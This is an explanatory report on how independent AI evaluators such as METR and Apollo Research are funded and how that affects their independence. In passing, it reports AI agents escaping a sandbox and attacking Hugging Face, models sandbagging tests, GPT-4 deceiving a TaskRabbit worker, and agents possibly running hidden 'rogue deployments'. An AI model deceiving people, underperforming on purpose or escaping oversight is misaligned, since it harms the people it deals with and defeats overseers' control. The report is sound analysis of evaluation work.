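# How donors fund independent AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research

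## What AI evaluators do and who can pay them

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test other companies' AI models or review what the developers claim about safety. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable of their time, which come from a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies also run their own safety tests, but outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge that the developer may lack, and they do not profit when the model sells.

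AI developers mostly choose whether to let outsiders evaluate their models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it, though Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says the code of practice under the Act names cases in which developers need an independent assessment. In the United States, executives of six companies signed a White House document in September 2026 that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The field of evaluators is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR reported, and many of the best-known ones were started with grants and gifts.

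### From access to report

An evaluation begins when the developer gives the evaluator access to a model, usually shortly before release. Access is commonly through an API, a connection that lets the evaluator's programs send prompts to the model and collect its answers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testers often share a single capped connection, so they run out of capacity before finishing a large test. Embedded evaluators get much more access, close to that of the developer's own employees. Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture.

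NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that study how to test AI, separates capability assessments, which test whether a model can do a specialised task as well as a professional, from propensity assessments, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Human uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with the model than with the resources they already have. Other evaluators examine the developer's safety procedures instead of the model.

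Many tests now concern agents, AI systems that take a long series of actions on a computer. To test an agent, the evaluator needs scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools) and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and the design of both affects the result. Sandboxes can fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped one during a safety test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

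Someone then has to interpret the scores. A low score may reflect a real limit, a badly built test, or a model that detected the test and deliberately performed below its ability. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from results about settings other than the ones tested. Evaluators can also check the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods and reasoning behind them, which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls confirmation. When outsiders apply different methods to the same safety claim, the Forum calls it robustness assessment.

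Some evaluators publish a full report on their own websites. Otherwise, their findings appear as a passage in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests and risks. These passages can give little detail about how the testers reached their results.

Time is the tightest constraint on evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess the Astra model and cut the scope of its assessment to fit, but got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Staff are expensive because evaluators compete with developers for the same people. Business Standard reported salaries of up to $503,000 in job postings at METR, whose chief executive said she was short of talent, not money. Computing costs rise as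 tests get longer. Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a hard cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

### METR, Apollo Research and their neighbours

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is an American nonprofit that grew out of the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents can do on a computer, and its best-known finding is that the length of the tasks they can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.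 It now also studies whether agents might act in ways that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and stop them. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR ranked developing the science of evaluation above doing audits itself, but by 2026 it was running a risk assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and investigating the Hugging Face attack alongside Redwood Research. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which donors may pay out over several years, so the figure is not yearly income. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free.

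Apollo Research specialises in a narrower danger, that a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions while appearing to cooperate. Until January 2026 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charity of its own. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because it did not expect to meet demand for its work at scale as a nonprofit. It has raised money from investors and is building products for sale, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents, while philanthropy still pays for part of its research and its governance work. Apollo is also small. In November 2026 it agreed with OpenAI to carry out an embedded assessment there with a team of six for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI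 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms of that engagement.

METR also belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page says that the nonprofit, which builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, founded and chairs the Forum. Other members include Guidelight and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group founded decades before the present wave of AI funding. Some organisations in the field do not test models. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded one of them, a think tank called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* gives its purpose as making outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. The field also includes ordinary businesses such as Vals AI, which measures how well models do tasks from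 particular industries.

### Five possible payers

Someone has to meet these costs, and there are five candidates: the developer, a government, donors, customers and investors.

The developer is the obvious funder, just as companies pay their own financial auditors. Anthropic pays for Accenture's embedded work directly, citing the urgency of the task, but said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. A developer wants to find faults before its users do, get a result that outsiders believe, and release on time, but these aims conflict when the result is bad.

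Governments want evidence to base rules and security decisions on, and they already pay evaluators a little. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and it lists the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among its supporters.

Donors to this field mostly want early warning of catastrophic risk and better methods for detecting it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, argued in its call for proposals on evaluations that capability tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Such donors have no product to protect, but they may find an alarming result more useful than a dull one, and critics of the evaluators have emphasized this.

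Businesses that buy AI systems and insurers that cover them want to know whether a product will work without exposing them to losses. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports the hope that these customers could push developers towards outside audits even if governments never require them. So far, this demand is more a prospect than a source of income for the nonprofits.

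Investors want the evaluator to grow and make money. They care about a particular finding only so far as it affects sales. A reputation for toughness may attract buyers but deter the developers that the evaluator relies on for access. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Apollo's investors bought into a company that sells monitoring tools as well as doing research.

### The philanthropic network

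Of the five, donors have mattered most to the nonprofits. Many of these donors belong to or sympathise with effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Part of the movement concluded that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and that few people were working to prevent it. That reasoning led donors to fund AI safety.

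The field's largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The two are legally separate, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, and Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, among other groups, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

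The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. It asks a changing group of recommenders to read the applications and propose where the money should go. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the process leaves recommenders very short of time. He said he worked well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. Longview Philanthropy runs pooled funds, which combine money from many donors and are distributed as grants by its staff.

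People as well as money move between the organisations in this network. Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed Longview's AI programme. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues from cases like his that most of the Forum's members belong to one ecosystem of EA charities and AI companies. The description fits some evaluators better than others. METR lists SFF and Longview among its supporters, but also three funders that did not grow out of effective altruism: the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. The list, which is incomplete, does not include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures.

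### Independence and the three levers

In financial auditing, an auditor is independent in fact if no outside influence biases its judgement, and independent in appearance if an outsider who knew its finances and ties would see no reason to suspect such influence. Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting for about as much as it charged for the audit. Any investor who knew this had reason to doubt the firm's independence, whether or not the audits were honest. The extent of the audit failures became public only around Enron's collapse in 2001.

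Outsiders can check in advance whether an evaluator appears independent by reading its contracts and donor lists, but an actual lack of independence may come to light years later or never. This is why people argue about evaluators' funding even when nobody has found a slanted report. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must judge appearance by asking whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading about all the conflicts behind it.

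Suspicion is better founded when a payer has some means of influence, and there are three levers to look for.

One way a developer can influence an evaluation is by choosing the evaluator. A developer that can pick among several will be tempted to pick the most agreeable, and the evaluators know it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. Developers can also limit what the evaluator examines. OpenAI acknowledged that its November 2026 agreement with METR covers less than METR had proposed. Donors influence the choice of evaluator indirectly, since their grants help decide which evaluators exist.

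The second way funders can influence evaluators is through the decision to renew funding, even if they never mention it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an auditor's worry about issuing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A nonprofit with one dominant donor has the same worry about that donor. Access to models can give companies similar influence. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies open their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

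The third lever is control of publication. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the developer and no payment that depends on the findings. Apollo's terms with OpenAI give it partial editorial control. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce, under its own terms with OpenAI, cannot publish results on models that the company uses only internally. A donor seldom has confidential information in a report and so has little reason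 to ask for cuts, but a developer has reason to ask for them whoever pays for the work.

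## How grants built METR and Apollo Research

Largely different donors paid for the early years of METR and Apollo Research. Apollo started on a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. METR started as a team inside another charity, which Open Philanthropy also supported, and its first large award came from a group of donors that had not grown out of effective altruism. The money reached the two organisations by several routes, some of which give donors much more influence than others.

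### METR's first years, inside another charity

In 2022 Beth Barnes set up an evaluation team, ARC Evals, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, who had worked with Barnes at OpenAI, ran the centre, which mostly researched how to make AI systems act in line with human interests. ARC Evals tested whether a model could keep itself running on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself, which the team called autonomous replication. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude, and the team concluded that neither model could take even fairly basic steps towards this. In an episode from the tests that became famous, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with impaired vision and persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

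ARC itself relied on grants. Open Philanthropy lists two, both for general support: $265,000 in March 2022 and $1,250,000 over two years in November 2022. The single figure of $1,515,000 in some accounts is the sum of the two.

METR says ARC kept this money separate from the evaluation team's work. The grant description is consistent with that, since Open Philanthropy described ARC as doing AI alignment research and did not mention evaluations. But a charity can spend general support as it sees fit, and ARC Evals was part of ARC. Even if ARC never paid evaluators from the grant, the grant freed up other money that ARC could spend on them. Open Philanthropy therefore helped fund the organisation that housed METR, though nothing in the grant descriptions suggests that it chose to fund METR's project specifically.

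The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also gave ARC $1.25 million in 2022, the same amount as Open Philanthropy's November grant. FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the best-known donors in effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that it now thought the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside during the bankruptcy and returned it to the bankruptcy estate in 2024, less legal and administrative expenses.

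ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision, because most of the grant was unspent and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for charities that had already spent their FTX money and were less likely to raise more. An evaluator whose only donor was in FTX's position would have had no existing supporters to replace the money.

In 2023 Longview Philanthropy recommended an early grant of $220,000 from its public fund specifically for the evaluation team, ARC Evals, according to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. Longview thought the team had one of the most promising and direct ways to influence AI governance, which was to test models for extremely dangerous abilities and require strong guarantees from the developers of any that had them. As of July 2023, the team could have made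 good use of millions of dollars over the next 18 months.

Donors to a pooled fund like Longview's have almost no way to put pressure on an evaluator, which may never learn their names. The fund's staff have influence because they decide whether to make a first grant and whether to renew it. Longview's grant to METR was too small for the threat of losing it to matter much, but it still had an effect, because a grant from a respected fund is a recommendation to other donors. Giving What We Can cited the grant as evidence that METR was effective.

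ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it renamed itself METR and said its incubation was over, according to METR's *Updates* list. METR could then raise money in its own name and had to file its own tax returns.

### The Audacious award

Ten months later, in October 2024, the Audacious Project committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy. About $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, which leaves about $21 million for RAND. The announcement did not give a payment schedule. METR now describes the award as its "first institutional-scale funding".

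In their joint project, RAND studied how people might misuse AI, while METR studied what AI systems could do on their own. Ella Guest of RAND and Barnes led the research. RAND (2024) said the project would develop tools that all frontier developers could use, share its methods with other researchers to help new evaluators get started, and test each new generation of frontier models before release.

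Each year the Audacious Project selects a group of projects and brings together wealthy donors to fund them, with help from the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits. Its donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, the Skoll Foundation and Emerson Collective. Canary was one of ten projects chosen in 2024, and most of the others had nothing to do with AI. They included a school-meals organisation, a group that maps land use and a foundation for the Great Barrier Reef.

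The public announcements name the donors as a group and do not say which of them paid for Canary. If one of them disliked something METR published, it would be only one voice among several. The donors have most influence at the start, when they select the project and agree on what it will do. They have less influence later, because the Audacious Project supports a new group each year and a grantee has no obvious reason to expect a second award. The drawback for the evaluator is that it eventually has to replace a large part of its budget.

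There is one small sign that the award did not restrict what METR said. The project had promised tests before each release, but in January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that such testing was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. METR's largest funders had just agreed to pay for that testing. They may not have minded the criticism, so this is weak evidence about what would happen in a real disagreement.

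ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* has figures from METR's 2024 Form 990, the tax form on which American charities must report their finances each year. METR had revenue of $13,639,155. Contributions made up 99.7% of this and investment income the rest, with nothing earned from services. METR spent $8,234,524, about half of it on salaries and executive pay. It ended the year with net assets of $5,404,631, which equals its surplus for the year, so it had started 2024 with no reserves.

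The revenue figure is lower than METR's $17 million share of the Audacious award, so at least part of the award must count towards other years. Adding up press releases would make METR seem much richer in 2024 than it was.

The return also suggests that METR's separation from ARC took some time. Six of the staff and officers it lists received about $458,000 between them from a related organisation, on top of their METR pay. ProPublica's summary does not name the organisation, but it was probably ARC. Barnes, for example, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organisation. These payments show that METR's finances were not fully separate when it changed its name, though they do not show that Open Philanthropy's money paid for evaluations.

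### Matching pledges and small gifts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its money differently from both a pooled fund and the Audacious Project. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra sum would do at each applicant, and software turns these estimates into a proposed division of the budget. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their estimates, and the funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, makes the final decision. An evaluator therefore doesn't depend on a single grant officer, and the recommenders may be different people the next time it applies. But most of the money is still Tallinn's, and he chooses whose judgement to rely on.

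Some of the money comes as matching pledges, in which the donor promises to add to what others give, up to a limit. *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a record on the grant-data site Longterm Wiki, lists METR's award in SFF's 2025 round as $548,000, made up of a $120,000 ordinary grant and $428,000 in matching money. If that is right, most of the award depended on METR finding other donors.

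A matching pledge therefore encourages an evaluator to find more donors, which should make it less dependent on Tallinn. It also gives Tallinn more influence over where other people donate, because while the match lasts, a dollar given to METR brings in more money than a dollar given to an evaluator without one.

The $548,000 figure may be wrong. The site's automatic check rated the record only partly confirmed because the matching amount it found was for a different organisation, SecureBio, in 2023. METR says it has received money through SFF's recommendations, so only the amount is in doubt.

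METR also takes small donations. METR's *Why donate?* directs most donors to every.org, a donation platform that combines their gifts and passes them on as unrestricted money. A person who gives $50 this way has no influence over METR's work. METR doesn't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or gifts made at their direction.

### The $71 million and the donor list

METR raised its $71 million in commitments over six months and announced them on 14 August 2026. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, it plans to spend the money on work such as measuring what AI agents can do on their own, assessing risks at companies, testing the systems that monitor agents, investigating incidents, and studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

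The sum is more than five times METR's 2024 revenue and more than eight times its spending that year. METR's costs have risen fast, so the money may not last eight years. The best-paid person listed in the 2024 return received $243,560 from METR, but by 2026 METR's job postings offered up to about twice as much.

Barnes has given two accounts of what limits METR's growth. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username elizabethbarnes, she wrote that hiring was the main constraint and that fundraising limited hiring "to some degree", especially given how fast AI companies were raising pay. She ended the post by asking for donations, so METR has sought money directly from the effective altruism community, whatever the origins of its biggest award. By 2026 she was saying that METR lacked talent, not money. Both accounts can be true, since more money lets METR make better offers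 but doesn't increase the number of qualified people.

METR's website lists more donors than the few usually named in arguments about the organisation. Besides the Audacious Project, SFF, Longview, Pew and Packard, the list includes Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Astralis Foundation, the LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation and Expa.org. Individual donors include people from the trading firm Jane Street and people from the technology industry such as Dylan Field, co-founder of the design company Figma. Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that directs gifts to charities it considers effective, runs another of the pooled funds. METR's contract with the European AI Office provides only a small part of its income.

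The Spanish technology site Xataka counts three of these funders as closely linked to effective altruism: Longview, Effektiv Spenden and SFF. The count is fair, but it doesn't show how much each funder matters, because METR lists names without amounts. The Audacious award, for example, was worth about 30 times the $548,000 recorded for SFF. The list also doesn't show who gave to pooled funds such as Longview's.

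METR does not name Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its main supporters. This is some evidence that Coefficient is not a major direct donor, because METR would look bad if it had left out major funding from the largest grantmaker in the field. But its list of supporters ends with "many others", so the omission is not conclusive.

METR reports to its supporters on the work they fund. Its *Progress Report* (2026) covers March to June of that year and is mostly about its first Frontier Risk Report. For that study, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies use them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not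 hide a large one from an active investigation or protect it against a determined effort to shut it down.

Critics suspect that donors who worry about AI catastrophe want alarming findings. This result was mixed, and METR presented both halves to its funders. But METR also told them that larger and more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months, which is a reason to keep giving. Any nonprofit's report to donors is partly a request for more money, but outsiders can at least compare this one with the full study, which METR published.

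According to the progress report, donations also helped METR with much of its recent hiring, including researchers from leading doctoral programmes, some of its infrastructure contractors, who became full-time staff, and an experienced chief operating officer. Once an organisation has permanent staff, losing a big donor means dismissing people as well as cancelling projects, so more money doesn't always make an evaluator less dependent on its donors.

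### Apollo Research

Open Philanthropy played a much more direct part in Apollo's history. In June 2023 it recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for the new organisation's start-up costs, as Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records. Apollo planned to study how to tell whether AI models are safe, concentrating on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and on detecting whether models are deceptive. It also planned some governance research.

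The second grant provided $2,178,700 for general support. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* dates it to May 2024, eleven months after the first. By then, Open Philanthropy described Apollo mainly as a developer of evaluations, and interpretability had become one subject among several. The two grants total $3,714,180. Neither tied Apollo to a particular study, so it could change direction without asking permission.

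Both grants appear in the records of Good Ventures as well as Open Philanthropy, which shows how a recommended grant works. Open Philanthropy's staff examined each organisation, decided on a sum and wrote the justification. Good Ventures then listed the grant as its own, with the same amount and nearly the same text, as in its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Because Good Ventures relies on the recommendation, the evaluator's grant in effect depends on Open Philanthropy's decision alone.

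This funding route gives a donor more influence over an evaluator than the others do. One organisation's staff decide both whether to fund the evaluator and whether to renew the grant. The first decision can determine whether a new evaluator exists at all, and when a second grant comes within a year, the evaluator soon faces renewal. Even if the donor asks for nothing, a director who knows that the next grant depends on one team's opinion may avoid work that the team would find pointless, and nobody outside could tell. The donor has the least influence over publication, because a general support grant does not pay for a particular report that the donor could ask to see or change.

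Open Philanthropy could also influence the field before anyone applied for a grant. In its call for proposals on evaluations, it wrote that third-party evaluators already faced serious limits on their access to models, and that tighter security would make access harder. It concluded that the field needed better technical infrastructure, audit protocols and access rules. Researchers who wanted money could see which problems the donor thought were important. The problems are real and there is nothing improper about this, but a large donor that publishes its priorities will tend to lead the field to adopt them.

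Until Apollo became a public benefit corporation, its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that came out of the effective altruism movement. A fiscal sponsor normally reports a project's income within its own accounts, so outsiders cannot look up Apollo's yearly revenue for this period as they can METR's for 2024.

Open Philanthropy covered Apollo's start-up costs, so it is fair to say that it created Apollo. The claim that it also created METR is much weaker, because its known grants went to ARC and the documented award that first let METR operate on a large scale came from the Audacious Project.

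### Grants to other evaluators

The sums differ widely between SecureBio and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests models for weaknesses. FAR.AI's figure comes from *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and SecureBio's comes from the SFF record on Longterm Wiki. The table includes Apollo and METR for comparison.

| Evaluator | Period | Amount | Source of the money | Type of figure |
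|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Second half of 2023 | $548,000 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | One grant for general support |
| Apollo Research | June 2023 and May 2024 | $3,714,180 | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | Two grants added together |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | Over $30 million | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others | Commitments from several donors |
| METR | Six months to August 2026 | About $71 million | Several donors | Commitments from several donors |

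The rows are not directly comparable, because two are commitments and FAR.AI's money also pays for research and for growing the wider field. Some of these organizations share donors. SFF has supported SecureBio, FAR.AI and METR, and Schmidt Sciences has supported FAR.AI and METR. Coefficient Giving is one of FAR.AI's principal supporters.

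## Why METR refuses money from AI companies

METR asks donors, rather than the AI companies it assesses, to fund its work. It argues that support from many independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy, and it has made its rules on company money stricter over time. The companies could easily pay, and at least one, Anthropic, already pays Accenture for something similar.

### The rule and how it tightened

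METR "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, its reviews of developers' own assessments or its tests of frontier models. It also reports that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", though this is not a promise to refuse such funding in future. It "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through donor-advised funds. A donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity and later recommends where it should go, so on paper the grant comes from the charity. Without those words, an OpenAI employee could support METR through such a fund, and METR could still truthfully say that no employee had donated. The ban also keeps out matching gifts from companies. Google matches its employees' donations to charities, so a gift from one of its engineers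 could have brought in money from Google itself.

The rule's wording does not cover gifts from former employees or investors in the companies. An employee can also give to a pooled fund whose staff later decide on their own to fund METR, which is hard to call a gift made at the employee's direction. Nor does the rule cover free use of the companies' models, which METR openly accepts.

METR used to be more open to donations from employees of AI companies. In her fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes said that METR had not "to date" taken payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. She added in a footnote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, it was open to donations from individual employees of these companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.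 She almost certainly wrote the post in 2025, because a reply congratulated METR on winning the Audacious award "last year", and the award came in October 2024.

The old conditions dealt with two worries. A senior executive can influence whether METR gets access to a model, so a gift from one would look much like a payment from the company. The limit of half kept METR from depending on employees as a group, but it would still have allowed up to about $6.8 million of METR's $13.6 million revenue in 2024 to come from people who worked at the companies it was assessing. Many such people own shares in their employer and could lose money if METR published something damaging.

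Sometime between Barnes's post and October 2026, METR replaced these conditions with the ban. Its donation page doesn't give a date or reason for the change. METR's growth is a plausible explanation. By 2026 it was studying the internal models of four developers, which made any tie to their staff more awkward, and it had enough other donors to decline the employees' donations.

METR began refusing fees when it had less work to charge for. In December 2025 it still described its work with companies as preliminary evaluations and pilots, and had no formal arrangements with any developer. It kept the rule as it took on larger jobs, including reviews of developers' own risk assessments, for which a consultancy would charge a great deal.

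Barnes has also sold all her shares in OpenAI, where she used to work. She wrote that she did so "to minimize real or perceived CoI [conflict of interest] with METR's work". She said she would have sold sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate the shares. In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of their value. Auditors make a similar distinction between independence in fact and independence in appearance.

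### The argument for refusing

The argument for refusing AI companies' money has three premises. A developer that pays an evaluator can choose, reward or drop it. Readers cannot check the evaluator's work themselves. An evaluator that refuses the money gives up income, so it is probably not trying to please developers.

A company's payments give it more power over an evaluator when they make up a larger share of the evaluator's budget and are harder to replace. A company that pays 2% of the budget has little leverage if it threatens to leave. But very few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that lived on their fees would soon need all of them. METR's first Frontier Risk Report included four companies. If an evaluator relied on four clients paying equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a quarter.

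If METR charged AI developers, it could survive losing one as a client because it has large commitments from donors. Fees are both more tempting and more dangerous for a new evaluator with no reserves.

Refusing fees removes only the financial threat. Developers still control access, and Barnes has written that they can make life harder for critics even without legal power, for example by being less willing to collaborate on research or by enforcing confidentiality more strictly.

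A payer also influences which questions an evaluator asks, and this may be the better reason to refuse AI companies' money. METR says that independent funding has been crucial to its ability to pursue "the most promising research directions". In a randomised controlled trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks done with AI tools from early 2025 than on those done without, and they consistently overestimated how much the tools helped. A company that sells AI coding tools would have had little reason to commission this trial. METR published the result even though it was also awkward for any donor who supports METR out of concern that AI is advancing dangerously fast.

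Readers cannot check the work behind METR's assessments of companies. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, what it can do and when the evaluation will happen, and they refer to it by a codename.

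In October 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow this progress. METR acknowledged that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers have to take METR's word for those parts, which would be harder if Anthropic had paid for the report.

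Outsiders can check much of METR's other work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the method behind METR's best-known chart, which shows AI agents completing longer and longer tasks. Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people on them, drawn from a biased sample of its staff's peers. Some of his evidence comes from METR's own paper, which lists five ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, a program has to be able to score every answer, and few tasks penalize mistakes along the way. Witkin needed no inside information to make this case, and it would be just as convincing if a company had paid for the chart.

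The premise therefore supports refusing money for confidential assessments much more than for public research. METR can't easily separate the two, though, because money for one frees up money for the other. The chart also matters commercially. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is slowing, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the best score. If either company donated to METR, people would question whether it had bought its high scores.

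METR's refusal can be seen as a costly signal, an action that is evidence of a quality because those without it would find the action too expensive. An evaluator that planned to flatter AI developers would do so mainly for their fees. METR turns those fees down, so outsiders have some reason to think it has no such plan.

Refusing AI companies' money signals independence only if it costs METR something. If donors fully replace the fees, METR loses nothing, and if they give because it refuses, refusing brings in money. METR's fundraising page presents its independence as a reason to donate. The ban on gifts from AI company employees is a better signal, since these employees are often wealthy and worried about AI risk, and Barnes's earlier post shows that METR had been willing to take their money.

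METR's refusal to take money from AI companies is worthwhile even if it doesn't work as a signal to readers, because staff don't have to wonder, even unconsciously, whether a harsh paragraph will lose them a contract. This benefit is the same however much money METR gives up. It applies only to developers' money, though, and the refusal doesn't show readers whether donors' preferences affect the work.

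### How common refusal is

METR's refusal to take developers' money is not standard practice among evaluators. Accenture takes money from Anthropic, and Vals AI and Apollo Research are for-profit companies. An evaluator could even accept a fixed fee and still meet the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators.

An organization that relies on donations can still accept fees. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests for it, gets most of its funding from grants and gifts, but it also works under contract for AI developers, which it names on its *Funders* page. The table compares Epoch AI's position with METR's.

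| Kind of money | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees for testing models | "METR does not accept compensation for this work" | Accepts them; lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI |
| Other money from developers | "has not accepted funding from AI companies" | "we also receive funding" from organisations that include large AI companies |
| Gifts from developers' employees | "cannot accept" them | No rule on its funders page |
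| Government contracts | European AI Office | European AI Office and a British government department |
| Largest documented donor | The Audacious Project, about $17 million | Coefficient Giving, about $47.8 million since 2022 |

The Coefficient Giving figure is the sum of nine grants, the latest of which was $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch therefore relies far more on that one donor than METR appears to, even though it also takes money from AI developers.

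Epoch defends its contracts by saying that it prefers clients who will make important decisions about AI, and that it wants to learn from them. It asks whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes, though it makes exceptions on publication, for instance when advising governments on sensitive topics. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it isn't "inadvertently subsidising the work of our partners".

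A drawback of METR's policy is that when it assesses a developer for free, charitable donors subsidize some of the richest companies in the world, which can then mention the assessment in a system card. The same donors could have paid for malaria nets, or for research that no company would buy. METR's best answer is that the assessment is for the public and the developer is only its subject, just as a newspaper doesn't bill the companies it investigates. That answer is convincing when METR chooses the questions and publishes the results, but less so when the developer narrows the questions or redacts the results.

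Epoch also differs from METR on investments. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. Barnes sold her own OpenAI shares to avoid that kind of financial interest. Epoch's investment makes sense as a hedge, but Epoch also makes money when investors become more excited about AI, and it publishes data that investors read.

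### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

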